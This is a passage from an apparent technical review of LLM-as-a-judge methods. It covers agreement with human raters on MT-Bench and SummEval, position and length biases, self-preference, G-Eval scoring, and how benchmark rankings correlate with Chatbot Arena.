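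The same reasoning gives a human ceiling, the highest agreement a judge could be expected to reach when people disagree among themselves. Suppose a share p of raters, more than half, would choose A on some question. Two random raters then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², while a judge that picks A agrees with a random rater with probability p. If p were the same for every question, the 81% agreement between humans would mean that p is 0.89, so a judge that always picked the majority's choice would reach 89%. If people were unanimous on some questions and evenly split on all the others, the same judge would reach only 81%. Other mixtures fall in between.

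GPT-4's 85% is in the middle of this range, and it could have gained at most about four more points. This is approximate because the 81% and the 85% cover different sets of votes, but it suggests that even a much better judge could not have scored much higher on MT-Bench.

To reduce this problem, the researchers compared each judge's choice with the majority human vote on each question, counting an even split as half a match. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with the majority 85% of the time on the first turn, and a single human agreed with it 90% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 67% and 81%.

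However, the majority almost certainly included the single human's own vote. Zheng and colleagues do not say so, but their results support this. If a question has two voters who agree, each matches the majority. If they disagree, the vote is evenly split and each gets half a match. Agreement of 81% between humans would then give 81% + 19%/2 = 90.5% agreement with the majority, and the published figure is 90%. The same calculation gives 91% for the second turn, 81.5% for the first turn with ties and 83.5% for the second turn with ties, compared with published figures of 91%, 81% and 83%.

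Without the person's own vote, the "majority" on a question with two voters would be the other voter, and the 90% would drop to 81%. GPT-4 had no vote in the majority, so comparing it with the 90% is unfair. The researchers use the human figure as an upper bound for GPT-4, which is more reasonable, and that figure is close to the 89% calculated above.

Combining human votes can also favour the LLM judge. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) compares LLM judges with pooled human labels for code summaries and commit messages (short notes describing a change to a program). When the human raters disagreed, this comparison often made the judges appear to match or surpass the raters.

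### Models of similar strength

The 85% is an average over easy and hard comparisons. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with humans, excluding ties, rose with the difference between the two models' win rates, from about 70% for the closest pairs to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. The six models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which won only 2.1% of its coding comparisons, so many of the pairs were easy to judge.

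Position bias is also stronger when the two models are close in quality. GPT-4 gave the same verdict whichever answer came first in 98.8% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B, but in only 67.5% of those between GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1. GPT-4 therefore picks a winner less often in close comparisons, and its picks differ from the human's choice more often.

This matters because developers usually compare models of similar strength, such as a new version and the old one. Suppose people prefer the new version in 55% of comparisons, and the judge agrees with them 70% of the time whichever version they prefer. The judge will then favour the new version in 0.55 × 0.7 + 0.45 × 0.3 = 52% of comparisons. The new version's lead shrinks from ten points to four, so the developer needs about six times as many comparisons to detect it. If a slight bias toward the old version's style also switched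 the judge's choice to the old version in three of every hundred comparisons, the old version would win, and collecting more comparisons would make that wrong result look more certain.

There is disagreement about how much errors on close pairs matter. Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that researchers worry about them too much. They use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text a strength and predicts the probability of a win from the difference between two strengths. When two texts are nearly equal in strength, that probability is close to 50%, so a reversed verdict is weak evidence of a bad judge and has little effect on the final ranking. A reversed verdict on a very unequal pair is much stronger evidence.

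To test this, they simulated judges that all matched human choices 60% of the time but made their mistakes on different pairs. The judges that erred mainly on very unequal pairs produced much worse rankings. They then had six small models compare 200 school texts by how easy they were to understand, and 200 student essays by quality. When the order of the two texts was swapped, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict on 66% of the closest quarter of the school-text pairs and 96% of the most unequal quarter. Gemma-3-4B kept 22% of its verdicts overall and GPT-5.4-nano kept 78%, yet their rankings had similar correlations with the human one, at 0.68 and 0.69.

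Brocai and Becker are right about ranking a varied collection of texts. Their argument applies less well to choosing between two good chatbots, because then every pair of answers is close in quality. They accept that close pairs will matter more as models improve and for leaderboards of models with similar performance. There is some evidence that LLM judges also find it harder to agree with each other on close pairs. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), they agreed least when comparing Qwen3-32B with the smaller Qwen3-14B.

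### Position bias

Zheng and colleagues designed a hard test of position bias. GPT-3.5 answered each first-turn question twice, and the judges compared the two answers, which were often about equally good. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65.0% of the time, GPT-3.5 46.2% and Claude-v1 23.8%. Nearly all the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first.

Claude-v1 also apparently favoured the name "Assistant A". Renaming the assistants raised its consistency to 56.2% and moved its remaining bias from the first answer to the second.

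Adding three sample judgments to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5% and made each call four times as expensive, but it hardly changed GPT-4's agreement with humans. Consistency also varied by subject, from 36% on the humanities and 42% on writing to 86% on mathematics and coding. Despite its high consistency in mathematics, GPT-4 often endorsed wrong answers there.

Newer judges still have position bias, though its size varies widely with the texts. Norman and colleagues measured how often 17 judges changed their verdict when the two answers were swapped. On MT-Bench, the average was 9.9%, and the lowest rate was 3.5%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average was below GPT-4's earlier 35% partly because the answers in each pair came from different models, which made them easier to tell apart than Zheng and colleagues' pairs of GPT-3.5 answers. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 harder pairs in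 which one answer is objectively correct, the average was 17.3%.

Verdicts on summaries are much less stable. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges on 1,200 pairs each, without allowing ties. Swapping the order of the two summaries reversed between 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) and 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1) of verdicts, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. On MT-Bench, where ties were allowed, GPT-OSS-120b changed only 5.2% of its verdicts. A judge's flip rate on one test therefore doesn't reliably predict its flip rate on another.

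Small models tend to be less consistent judges. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Llama3-8B was inconsistent on 76% of 1,120 pairs, compared with 25% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite.

The direction of the bias can also change with the type of text. In Brocai and Becker's study, when GPT-5.4-mini's verdict changed with the order of the texts, it favoured the first text 97% of the time on school texts and 3% of the time on student essays. Correcting for a fixed preference for the first text would have made the essay results worse. Running both orders avoids this problem because it requires no assumption about which position the judge favours.

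### Longer answers

Zheng and colleagues tested whether LLM judges prefer longer answers even when the extra text adds no information. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased items before the originals. An explanation of how cells make proteins, for example, then described transcription twice and translation twice. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 of 23 cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in 2. All three judges called a tie when the two answers were identical.

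This test covers only one crude kind of padding. GPT-4 could succeed on it and still prefer longer answers that add a little relevant detail, which are harder to tell from better ones. In the rewriting tests by Tripathi and colleagues, described earlier, wordier rewrites were among those that led judges to reverse their preferences.

Norman and colleagues found almost no sign of verbosity bias in 21 newer judges. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two answers was below 0.011 for every judge. They conclude that verbosity bias has become much less of a practical concern, but warn that they used only one prompt and one measure.

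Their correlation between length and winning is surprisingly low, because even an unbiased judge should show some correlation if stronger models also tend to write longer answers. A value near zero could mean that length and quality are unrelated in these data, that the judges penalise length slightly, or that the calculation cancelled out a real effect. Zheng and colleagues used a cleaner test: they padded a fixed answer, so its content stayed the same.

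### Mathematics

To reduce GPT-4's errors in grading mathematics, Zheng and colleagues also tried telling it to solve the problem before grading, all in one prompt. It still failed in 6 of 20 cases, compared with 3 of 20 when they gave it a reference solution.

The reason seems to be that GPT-4 read the assistants' answers before it wrote its own solution. One question was how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. The answer is 19, and GPT-4 got it right when asked separately. As a judge, it copied one assistant's working almost word for word, including the miscount that led to 20, and declared that assistant the winner. The judge has to work out its solution without seeing the wrong answers.

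Strong models have since become much better at judging correctness, although this hardly shows in MT-Bench results. The table gives results from Norman and colleagues for four judges. The newer models ran with extended reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum. The percentages exclude items that are ties in the human reference.

| Judge | Agreement with humans on MT-Bench | Correct on JudgeBench |
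|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 83.2% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 84.9% | 96.4% |

JudgeBench scores don't reflect mathematics alone, because the benchmark also covers coding, writing and analysis. The four judges' scores differ by less than two points on MT-Bench but by nearly thirty on JudgeBench. Choosing a judge by its MT-Bench agreement could therefore easily lead someone to pick one that fails to identify the correct answer to a third of the harder questions.

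### Self-preference

Zheng and colleagues suspected that LLM judges might favour their own answers. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than humans did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. They concluded that they had too little data to tell whether the judges were biased towards their own answers. A proper experiment would need the same answer written in two models' styles, and it is hard to change the style without changing the quality.

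Later work has mostly tried to separate self-preference from quality. A strong model may score its own answers higher because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares the judge's scores with "gold judgments", which stand in for the real quality of each answer.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) examines another possible explanation for apparent self-preference. A judge tends to make more mistakes, both in answering and in judging, on questions it finds difficult. If it votes for its own wrong answer, it may simply be unable to tell that the answer is wrong. The proposed check compares how often a judge wrongly votes for its own answer with how often it wrongly votes for another model's incorrect answer. Across 37,448 queries, only 51% of the initial findings of self-preference remained statistically significant after this check.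 Self-preference is probably real in some judges, but less common than the earlier tests implied.

### Later pairwise comparisons with human votes

The researchers published their data, which made much of the later work possible. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) contains 33,000 Arena conversations with votes from over 13,000 users, along with 3,300 expert votes on MT-Bench. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) describes AlpacaFarm, a separate project from around the same time, as a framework for collecting and simulating human preferences. Those preferences were meant for training models, while the related AlpacaEval uses an LLM judge to test how well models follow instructions.

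Some researchers have used Zheng and colleagues' human figures as a general standard. *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional-support chatbots, compares its own judges with the 63% and 81%. Pairs of those judges agreed 66% to 76% of the time with ties and 82% to 91% without. Both ranges are higher than the human figures, but those figures come from graduate students comparing answers on topics such as coding and Hawaii in 2023, so they don't show how often people would agree about emotional support.

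Norman and colleagues repeated the MT-Bench comparison on 2,391 pairs with expert votes. Their 21 LLM judges agreed with the humans 79% to 85% of the time, so the best 2026 models did no better than GPT-4 apparently had in 2023. Humans also disagree with one another, which limits how often a judge can agree with them and can explain some of the lack of improvement.

The comparison also hides some progress. Zheng and colleagues left out votes where either GPT-4 or the human called a tie, which removed the pairs on which GPT-4 contradicted itself. Norman and colleagues left out only the human ties, so their judges had to name the right winner on difficult pairs too. But they asked for each verdict with the answers in only one order, so a judge could pick the human's choice partly because of its position. Because the two 85% figures measure different things, comparing them doesn't show how much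 judges have improved.

Recent judges look worse when compared with Arena votes. Han and Kim's kappas, described earlier, were low. In a July 2026 account of its automated scoring, Arena reports that GPT-5 and two Gemini 3 models have difficulty choosing between strong answers when neither is clearly better. It says its own model, trained on millions of votes, predicts human preferences 8% to 10% more accurately.

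In a small-scale test, Zheng and colleagues trained Vicuna-13B as a judge on 20,000 Arena votes. Before training, it was almost useless as a judge and often failed to give its verdict in the required format. Afterwards, it agreed with voters 85.5% of the time when ties were excluded, close to GPT-4's 87%, but only 56.8% of the time when they were included, compared with GPT-4's 64%. Training on votes teaches a model what a site's visitors tend to prefer, including any liking they have for confident or attractive answers. This helps it predict votes on the same site, but doesn't make it better at noticing that an answer is wrong.

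## Scoring single texts: summaries and dialogue

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena tested judges on choosing between two answers. Most early work on summaries and dialogue used direct scoring and measured how well the judge's scores correlated with human ratings. Several of these studies used the same human ratings, from the SummEval dataset, so we can work out why their conclusions differed.

### The human ratings

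*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) collected the summaries that 16 systems from 2017 to 2019 produced for 100 English news articles. Three experts scored each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence (how well the sentences fit together as a whole), fluency (how well written each sentence is), consistency (whether the summary contains only facts the article supports) and relevance (whether it picks out the important content). Crowdworkers also rated the summaries, but later studies generally use the average of the experts' scores.

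A summary can score high on one quality and low on another. One system summarised a story about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover, and wrote that the incident was "caught on camera camera camera". The experts gave this summary 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency. Another summary of the same story read smoothly but got facts wrong, and they gave it 4.7 for fluency and 2.0 for consistency.

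The three experts' scores agree more closely than independent scores would. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41 after the first round. The experts then reviewed scores that differed by more than two points, while able to see each other's scores, and alpha rose to 0.71.

Consistency scores also vary little, which tends to lower their correlations. Most systems averaged above 4.8 for consistency, probably because they copied much of their wording from the article, while averages for coherence ran from 2.28 to 4.18.

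Studies often use two other datasets alongside SummEval, Topical-Chat and QAGS. Topical-Chat contains replies from dialogue systems that were meant to use an interesting fact in the conversation. Its human ratings cover naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness (use of the fact). QAGS tests only whether summaries are factually consistent. Its summaries of news articles come from CNN/DailyMail, where they stay close to the article's wording, and XSum, where they rephrase it more freely.

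### How G-Eval produces a score

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) proposed a direct scoring method that starts with a prompt describing the task and defining one quality. For coherence, it uses the definition that SummEval's human raters received, which says that a summary should build from sentence to sentence and not be "a heap of related information".

They then added the line "Evaluation Steps:" and let the model continue. For coherence, it wrote three steps: read the article and identify its key points, check whether the summary covers them in a clear and logical order, and give a score from 1 to 5. Liu and colleagues call this a chain of thought, a term that usually refers to reasoning about the case at hand. Here the model writes the steps before it sees any summary, and the same steps apply to all of them. The second step also partly measures relevance, since a coherent summary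 can still leave out key points.

The full prompt contains the definition, the steps, the article and the summary, and ends with a form to fill in. The form is marked "scores ONLY" and ends with "Coherence:", so the model should write a number next.

The simplest approach would be to record that number. Liu and colleagues found that models often gave most texts the same rating, such as 3, and wrote whole numbers even when the prompt requested decimals. They therefore multiplied each possible rating by the probability that the model would write it, and added up the results:

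score = Σ p(s) × s

The table shows this for two summaries with invented probabilities.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely rating | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 2 | 2.57 |
| Summary B | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2 | 1.89 |

For Summary A, the sum is 0.05 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 + 0.40 × 3 + 0.08 × 4 + 0.02 × 5 = 2.57. Both summaries would get a 2 if the judge gave its most likely rating. The weighted scores also reflect that a 3 was almost as likely as a 2 for A, and that the judge leaned towards a 1 for B.

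Users could not see GPT-4's probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated them by asking for each rating 20 times. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, to 1, so that each score would come up roughly in proportion to its probability. If one reply was a 1, nine were 2, eight were 3 and two were 4, the final score would be their average, 51/20 = 2.55.

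With 20 samples, the estimate for Summary A has a standard error of about 0.18, so two summaries whose true scores differ by 0.1 points could easily swap ranks in a rerun.

### Results with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Liu and colleagues calculated Spearman's rho across the systems for each article, then averaged over articles. They compared G-Eval with ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, and with UniEval, an evaluator based on a smaller language model that scores a text by answering a question about each quality. The last three rows of the table show GPT-4 with parts of the method removed. For the last row, they asked GPT-4 only for a score from 1 to 5 on each quality.

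| Method | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.167 | 0.160 | 0.115 | 0.326 | 0.192 |
| UniEval | 0.575 | 0.446 | 0.449 | 0.426 | 0.474 |
| G-Eval, GPT-3.5 | 0.440 | 0.386 | 0.424 | 0.385 | 0.401 |
| G-Eval, GPT-4 | 0.582 | 0.507 | 0.506 | 0.547 | 0.514 |
| GPT-4, no probabilities | 0.560 | 0.501 | 0.505 | 0.511 | 0.502 |
| GPT-4, no evaluation steps | 0.564 | 0.493 | 0.483 | 0.538 | 0.500 |
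| GPT-4, bare request | 0.513 | 0.421 | 0.447 | 0.479 | 0.479 |

The well-known average of 0.514 for G-Eval with GPT-4 doesn't match the four correlations reported beside it, which average 0.536. The reported average for the bare request is 0.479, but its correlations average 0.465. Either the averages or some of the separate figures must be wrong. G-Eval with GPT-4 ranks first either way, but the benefit of the full method over a bare request could be 0.035 or about 0.07.

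The choice of model mattered more than the prompt. GPT-4 with a bare request did better than GPT-3.5 with the whole method. The evaluation steps and the probabilities each raised GPT-4's average by less than 0.02.

On the dialogue benchmark Topical-Chat, G-Eval's scores had an average Spearman correlation with human ratings of 0.588 using GPT-4 and 0.585 using GPT-3.5, compared with 0.417 for UniEval. The gap was much smaller for Pearson correlation, where G-Eval using GPT-4 averaged 0.575 and UniEval 0.552.

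The stronger model mattered more for factual consistency. On QAGS, G-Eval's average Spearman correlation was 0.611 with GPT-4 and 0.461 with GPT-3.5, while UniEval's was 0.575. BARTScore, an older metric based on how probable a language model finds the summary, nearly matched GPT-4 on the CNN/DailyMail summaries (0.680 against 0.685), which copy enough of the source's wording for copying to be a useful clue to accuracy. The XSum summaries copy too little for that clue to help, and BARTScore's correlation on them fell to 0.159, while GPT-4's was 0.537.

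### Why Kendall's tau rose without the probabilities

Removing the probabilities lowered GPT-4's average Spearman correlation but raised its Kendall's tau, from 0.418 to 0.446. Liu and colleagues attribute the rise to whole-number ratings, which give many summaries the same score.

Suppose a human ranks six summaries from worst to best with no ties. In that order, an LLM judge's whole-number ratings are 2, 2, 2, 4, 4 and 4, and its weighted scores are 2.1, 1.9, 2.3, 4.2, 3.8 and 4.4.

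| | Whole numbers | Weighted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the right order | 9 | 13 |
| Pairs in the wrong order | 0 | 2 |
| Tied pairs | 6 | 0 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.88 | 0.89 |

The weighted scores separate all six tied pairs and get four of them right, which is better than guessing. Tau-b still falls, because its correction for ties favours a judge that ties the difficult pairs. On Deutsch and colleagues' measure, which gives credit for correct ties, the weighted scores do better, 87% to 60%.

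Liu and colleagues conclude that the higher tau does not reflect a better judge. This is probably mostly right, but a tie is sometimes correct. The consistency averages in SummEval are so close to 5 that the experts must have given many summaries the same score, and a judge that scores those summaries differently makes distinctions the experts didn't. Tau rose most for consistency, from 0.425 to 0.459, and least for relevance, from 0.433 to 0.444, as one would expect if some of the ties were correct.

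### Scoring by probability

*GPTScore* (Fu, Ng and colleagues, 2023) scores a text by its probability under a language model instead of asking the model for a rating. To evaluate a summary, it gives the model the article and an instruction such as "Generate a fluent and grammatical summary". The score is the sum of the log probabilities the model assigns to the summary's tokens (words or parts of words), each given the instruction, the article and the tokens before it. The idea is that a model told to write fluently will assign a higher probability to a fluent summary than to a clumsy one.

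The method needs no human examples. Fu and colleagues tested it with 19 models on 37 datasets and 22 qualities. Liu and colleagues report that its average Spearman correlation on SummEval was 0.417, well above ROUGE-1's but below UniEval's. One weakness is that a good summary can be improbable because it is unusual.

Training a model to follow instructions did not reliably help. On ratings of whole conversations, the average correlation was 0.543 for an earlier version of GPT-3 and 0.135 for text-davinci-003, a later version of the same size that OpenAI trained on human feedback. Such training changes the probabilities a model assigns to texts. Those probabilities may then be a less accurate measure of quality, even as the model gets better at answering direct questions about quality.

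### Stories and English teachers

In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, Chiang and Lee (2023) gave models the same instructions and questions as human raters. Three English teachers and four models scored 200 short stories by people on a Reddit forum and 200 by GPT-2, which is much weaker than its successors. The teachers, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT all gave the human stories higher average scores for grammar, cohesiveness, likability and relevance to the writing prompt. The other two models, which were weaker, showed no clear preference.

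Chiang and Lee concluded that LLMs also give higher ratings to texts that experts rate higher. This holds for the average ratings of human-written and GPT-2 stories, but the gap between the two varied a lot from judge to judge. For likability, the teachers gave the human-written stories an average of 3.78 and GPT-2's stories 2.59. Text-davinci-003 gave them 3.99 and 3.84, and ChatGPT gave them 2.44 and 1.59.

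Agreement on individual stories was much weaker. Kendall's tau between text-davinci-003 and the teachers ranged from 0.12 for the grammar of GPT-2's stories to 0.43 for their relevance. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.41 between pairs of teachers, so the model agreed with the teachers about as well as they agreed with each other. The comparison somewhat favours the model, because Chiang and Lee correlated the average of its three scores for each story with the average of all three teachers' scores, but correlated individual teachers' scores with each other.

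The teachers' low agreement with one another also limits what the study can show, especially about likability, where they disagreed most. When human judges barely agree, an LLM can easily agree with them as much as they agree with one another.

### ChatGPT on SummEval

Two studies from early 2023 tested ChatGPT on SummEval and reached broadly positive conclusions. Wang, Liang and colleagues (*Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?*, 2023) had it rate one quality at a time, using four prompts. The prompts asked for either a score from 0 to 100 or one to five stars, with or without a reference summary. The Spearman correlation with human scores, calculated for each article and then averaged, ranged from 0.402 to 0.425, compared with 0.192 for ROUGE-1.

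The order reversed on RealSumm, another set of news summaries, where one of their ChatGPT prompts had a correlation of 0.195 with human scores and ROUGE-1 had 0.498. RealSumm's annotators had split each reference summary into pieces of content and counted how many appeared in the system's summary. The human score therefore depended on similarity to the reference, which is close to what ROUGE measures. A good summary that selected different facts would score badly on both measures, even if an independent reader thought highly of it.

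On a set of short machine-written stories, ChatGPT's scores had a correlation of up to 0.507 with human ratings. ROUGE-1's correlation was 0.014, since it relies on word matching, which works poorly for open-ended writing.

Gao, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT*, asked ChatGPT for all four SummEval scores in a single short prompt that did not define the qualities. Per-article correlations ranged from 0.419 to 0.561, slightly higher than Wang and colleagues' results with longer prompts. Adding definitions made little difference on average, raising the correlation for consistency but lowering it for fluency.

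When the researchers also added step-by-step instructions from the original human evaluation, the correlation per article was lower than with definitions alone for three of the four qualities and negligibly higher for fluency. Agreement on the systems' average scores fell from between 0.83 and 0.90 with the short prompt to between −0.15 and 0.34. This is odd because averaging normally improves agreement. Unusable replies, which the researchers treated as missing, might explain the drop if they affected some systems more than others.

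G-Eval's steps helped GPT-4 slightly, but the model generated them and they covered one quality at a time. The two studies differed in the model, the wording and the number of qualities per prompt, so their results don't show whether steps help in general.

In one example, changing the prompt changed ChatGPT's scores. An article reported that the television pundit Paul Merson had criticised Andros Townsend, a footballer who came on as a late substitute. A summary wrongly said that Merson was the substitute. All three experts gave the summary 1 for consistency, and they gave it 2, 1 and 1 for coherence. ChatGPT gave it 2 on every criterion with the short prompt, but 1 for both consistency and coherence when the prompt included the definitions. G-Eval's published example, which opens with the same sentence, received 2.59 for coherence.

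### "Not yet human-level"

In *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (2023), Shen, Cheng and colleagues drew a much more negative conclusion from the same dataset. They used only the 12 systems that write their own sentences, leaving out those that copy whole sentences from the article. In their main method, ChatGPT or GPT-4 gave a one-sentence reason and then a score.

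Their correlations are fairly similar to the others. The table shows Spearman's rho averaged over the four qualities. The "pooled" correlations cover all the summaries at once.

| Study | Judge | Per article | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4 | 0.514 | – |
| Wang and colleagues, scale of 0 to 100 | ChatGPT | 0.425 | 0.368 |
| Gao and colleagues, short prompt | ChatGPT | 0.462 | 0.459 |
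| Shen and colleagues, reason first | ChatGPT | – | 0.386 |
| Shen and colleagues, reason first | GPT-4 | – | 0.482 |

Pooling alone lowered Wang and colleagues' result by 0.057. The two GPT-4 results differ by only 0.032, so the grouping, the choice of systems or the prompt could be enough to explain the difference.

The studies applied different standards. Liu, Wang and Gao and their colleagues mainly asked whether LLMs agreed with humans better than older metrics did, and found that they did on SummEval. Shen and colleagues accepted this but asked whether an LLM could replace the human raters, which requires it to get close comparisons right and treat all systems alike.

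They first compared every pair of systems. ChatGPT agreed with the humans on which system was better in 58.5 of 66 pairs, averaged over the four qualities. Among the 11 pairs closest in quality, it agreed on 7, compared with 3.67 expected from random guessing. GPT-4 did no better, agreeing on 56 of the 66 and 6.75 of the 11. Eleven pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but the drop in agreement on close pairs resembles what Zheng and colleagues found for chatbots of similar strength.

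Shen and colleagues then tested whether judges are less reliable on better systems. They calculated each system's average human score and the correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores, then correlated those two numbers across the 12 systems. The result should be near zero if the judge works equally well on good and bad systems. It was −0.81 for ChatGPT on consistency and −0.96 for GPT-4 on relevance.

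Less variation in the better systems' scores could explain part of this decline, even if the judge made the same errors everywhere. This explanation fits consistency well, because the best systems averaged close to 5. It fits relevance less well, because the best systems averaged only about 4.3, so the GPT-4 result on relevance is better evidence of a real weakness. ROUGE's correlations did not decline significantly, but they were already so low that they had little room to fall.

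ChatGPT also sometimes confused the qualities it was scoring. It lowered consistency scores because a summary was repetitive, or fluency scores because details were missing. Its scores were well below the human scores when it gave a reason before the score. They were higher, and closer to the human scores on most qualities, when it chose from five set descriptions. Such offsets from human scores also occur with newer models, as in the air traffic study.

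In Gao and colleagues' data, a single expert's scores had per-article correlations of 0.61 to 0.89 with the average of all three experts' scores, much higher than ChatGPT's. This comparison overstates the gap between ChatGPT and a human judge, because the average included the expert's own scores and the experts had already revised their scores after seeing each other's.

### A preference for machine-written summaries

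Liu and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 favours text written by language models. They reused data from a study in which human annotators compared summaries of the same news articles by freelance writers and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5's summaries higher average scores whether the annotators had preferred those summaries, preferred the writers' or called the two equally good. The differences were small, with every average between 3.75 and 4.0 on the five-point scale.

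They offer two explanations. The first is that good summaries are hard to tell apart, as even the annotators agreed with each other only slightly (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07). The second is that the model may use the same idea of quality when judging as when writing, so text by a similar model fits its criteria especially well. They warn that a model trained on such scores could learn to satisfy its own criteria rather than those of human readers.

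The low agreement between human judges (an alpha of 0.07) weakens the evidence for bias, because chance largely determined which summaries went into the "human summary is better" group. If GPT-4 scored GPT-3.5's summaries slightly higher overall, for good reasons or bad ones, it would tend to do so in all three groups. However, the difficulty of judging the summaries can't explain the result alone, because random errors would not consistently favour one side.

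The experiment also doesn't strictly test self-preference, because GPT-4 was judging a different model. Liu and colleagues assumed that the two models write similarly. Chiang and Lee's results for GPT-2 show that LLM judges don't always prefer machine-written text. A judge may favour text that resembles its own writing, or polished text in general. The later studies described in the previous section try to separate self-preference from real differences in quality and from ordinary judging mistakes.

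SummEval can't settle the question for current models, because all its summaries come from systems of 2017 to 2019. A judge could match the experts on them and still favour the style of a 2026 chatbot. Researchers still use the dataset, and *Beyond Consensus* (2026) tests GPT-4o-mini and several Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 models on 700 of its summaries. Fabbri and colleagues published the experts' scores in 2020, so newer judges may also have seen some of them in training, which would inflate their agreement with the experts.

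## Ranking whole models: correlation with human leaderboards

The evidence so far mostly concerns verdicts on single texts, but other studies compare rankings of whole models. A benchmark gives many models the same prompts, an LLM judge scores their answers, and the average scores determine the ranking. Researchers then compare this ranking with the one on Chatbot Arena, which turns visitors' votes into a rating for each model. They usually report a Spearman correlation, which is often above 0.9. Averaging tends to make this correlation much higher than agreement on individual votes would suggest.

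### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

In AlpacaEval, the tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, answer the same 805 English instructions. For each instruction, a judge also based on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities.

Win rates depended heavily on response length. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked models to answer either concisely or in as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo, which scores 50% against itself, fell to 22.9% when asked to be concise and rose to 64.3% when asked for detail. Claude 2.1 rose from 15.7% to 24.4% when asked for detail, which would have put it well ahead of the June 2023 version of GPT-4, at 15.8%.

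To correct for this, the researchers fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(tested model wins) = logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d/s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ]

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any number z into a probability. The first term is the difference in general strength between the tested model m and the baseline b. In the second term, d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ measures how much length affects the judge's preference. The tanh function levels off, so extra length has little effect once an answer is already much longer than the other. The third term accounts for the difficulty of instruction x, since a model may do relatively better on hard instructions than on easy ones.

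The researchers then set the length term to zero, calculate the probability of winning for each instruction and average the results. The average is the win rate the regression predicts for answers of equal length. Suppose the strength term is −0.4, the instruction term is 0, φ is 1 and the tested model's answer is one standard deviation longer. The length term is tanh(1) = 0.76, so the predicted chance of winning is logistic(0.36) = 59%. Without the length term, it is logistic(−0.4) = 40%, so the tested model is now predicted to lose.

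After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the three styles. The Spearman correlation with the Arena, measured on 38 models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The typical (root-mean-square) gap between a model's ranks on the two leaderboards shrank from about 3.8 places to 2.2. The evidence for an improvement is suggestive but not conclusive. A bootstrap test, which repeats the calculation on resampled data, gave a p-value of 0.07 for the difference from the original AlpacaEval and 0.06 for the difference from MT-Bench, which had 34 models in common with the Arena.

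Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes people want to compare answers as if they were equally long. A longer answer is sometimes better because of its extra content. The higher correlation suggests that the judge gave length more weight than Arena voters did, but it doesn't show that length should be ignored.

### Which models are in the ranking

A few months later, *Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reported a much lower correlation for length-controlled AlpacaEval, 82.14% with the Arena's English ranking. It reported 82.86% for MT-Bench and 85.71% for Arena-Hard, described below. The paper proposed a system in which one LLM writes questions, two others debate them and a committee of LLMs picks the winner. This system had a correlation of 91.67% when tested on nine models, chosen as the best or latest of well-known families from the Arena's top 30.

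Some of these figures probably cover fewer than nine models, perhaps because the older benchmarks lacked published scores for the rest. Spearman's rho can take only certain values for a given number of models. If there are no ties, nine models cannot produce 82.14% or 82.86%, but seven can produce the first and six the second. With seven models, swapping two neighbours can change the correlation by almost four points, which is the gap between AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

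The range of quality matters as much as the number of models. Suppose people rank four strong models A, B, C, D, and a benchmark ranks them B, D, A, C. Suppose also that the two rankings agree completely on a group of weaker models.

| Models in the ranking | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Four strong and eight weak | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Four strong and four weak | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Four strong and two weak | 0.71 | 0.60 |
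| Four strong only | 0.00 | 0.00 |

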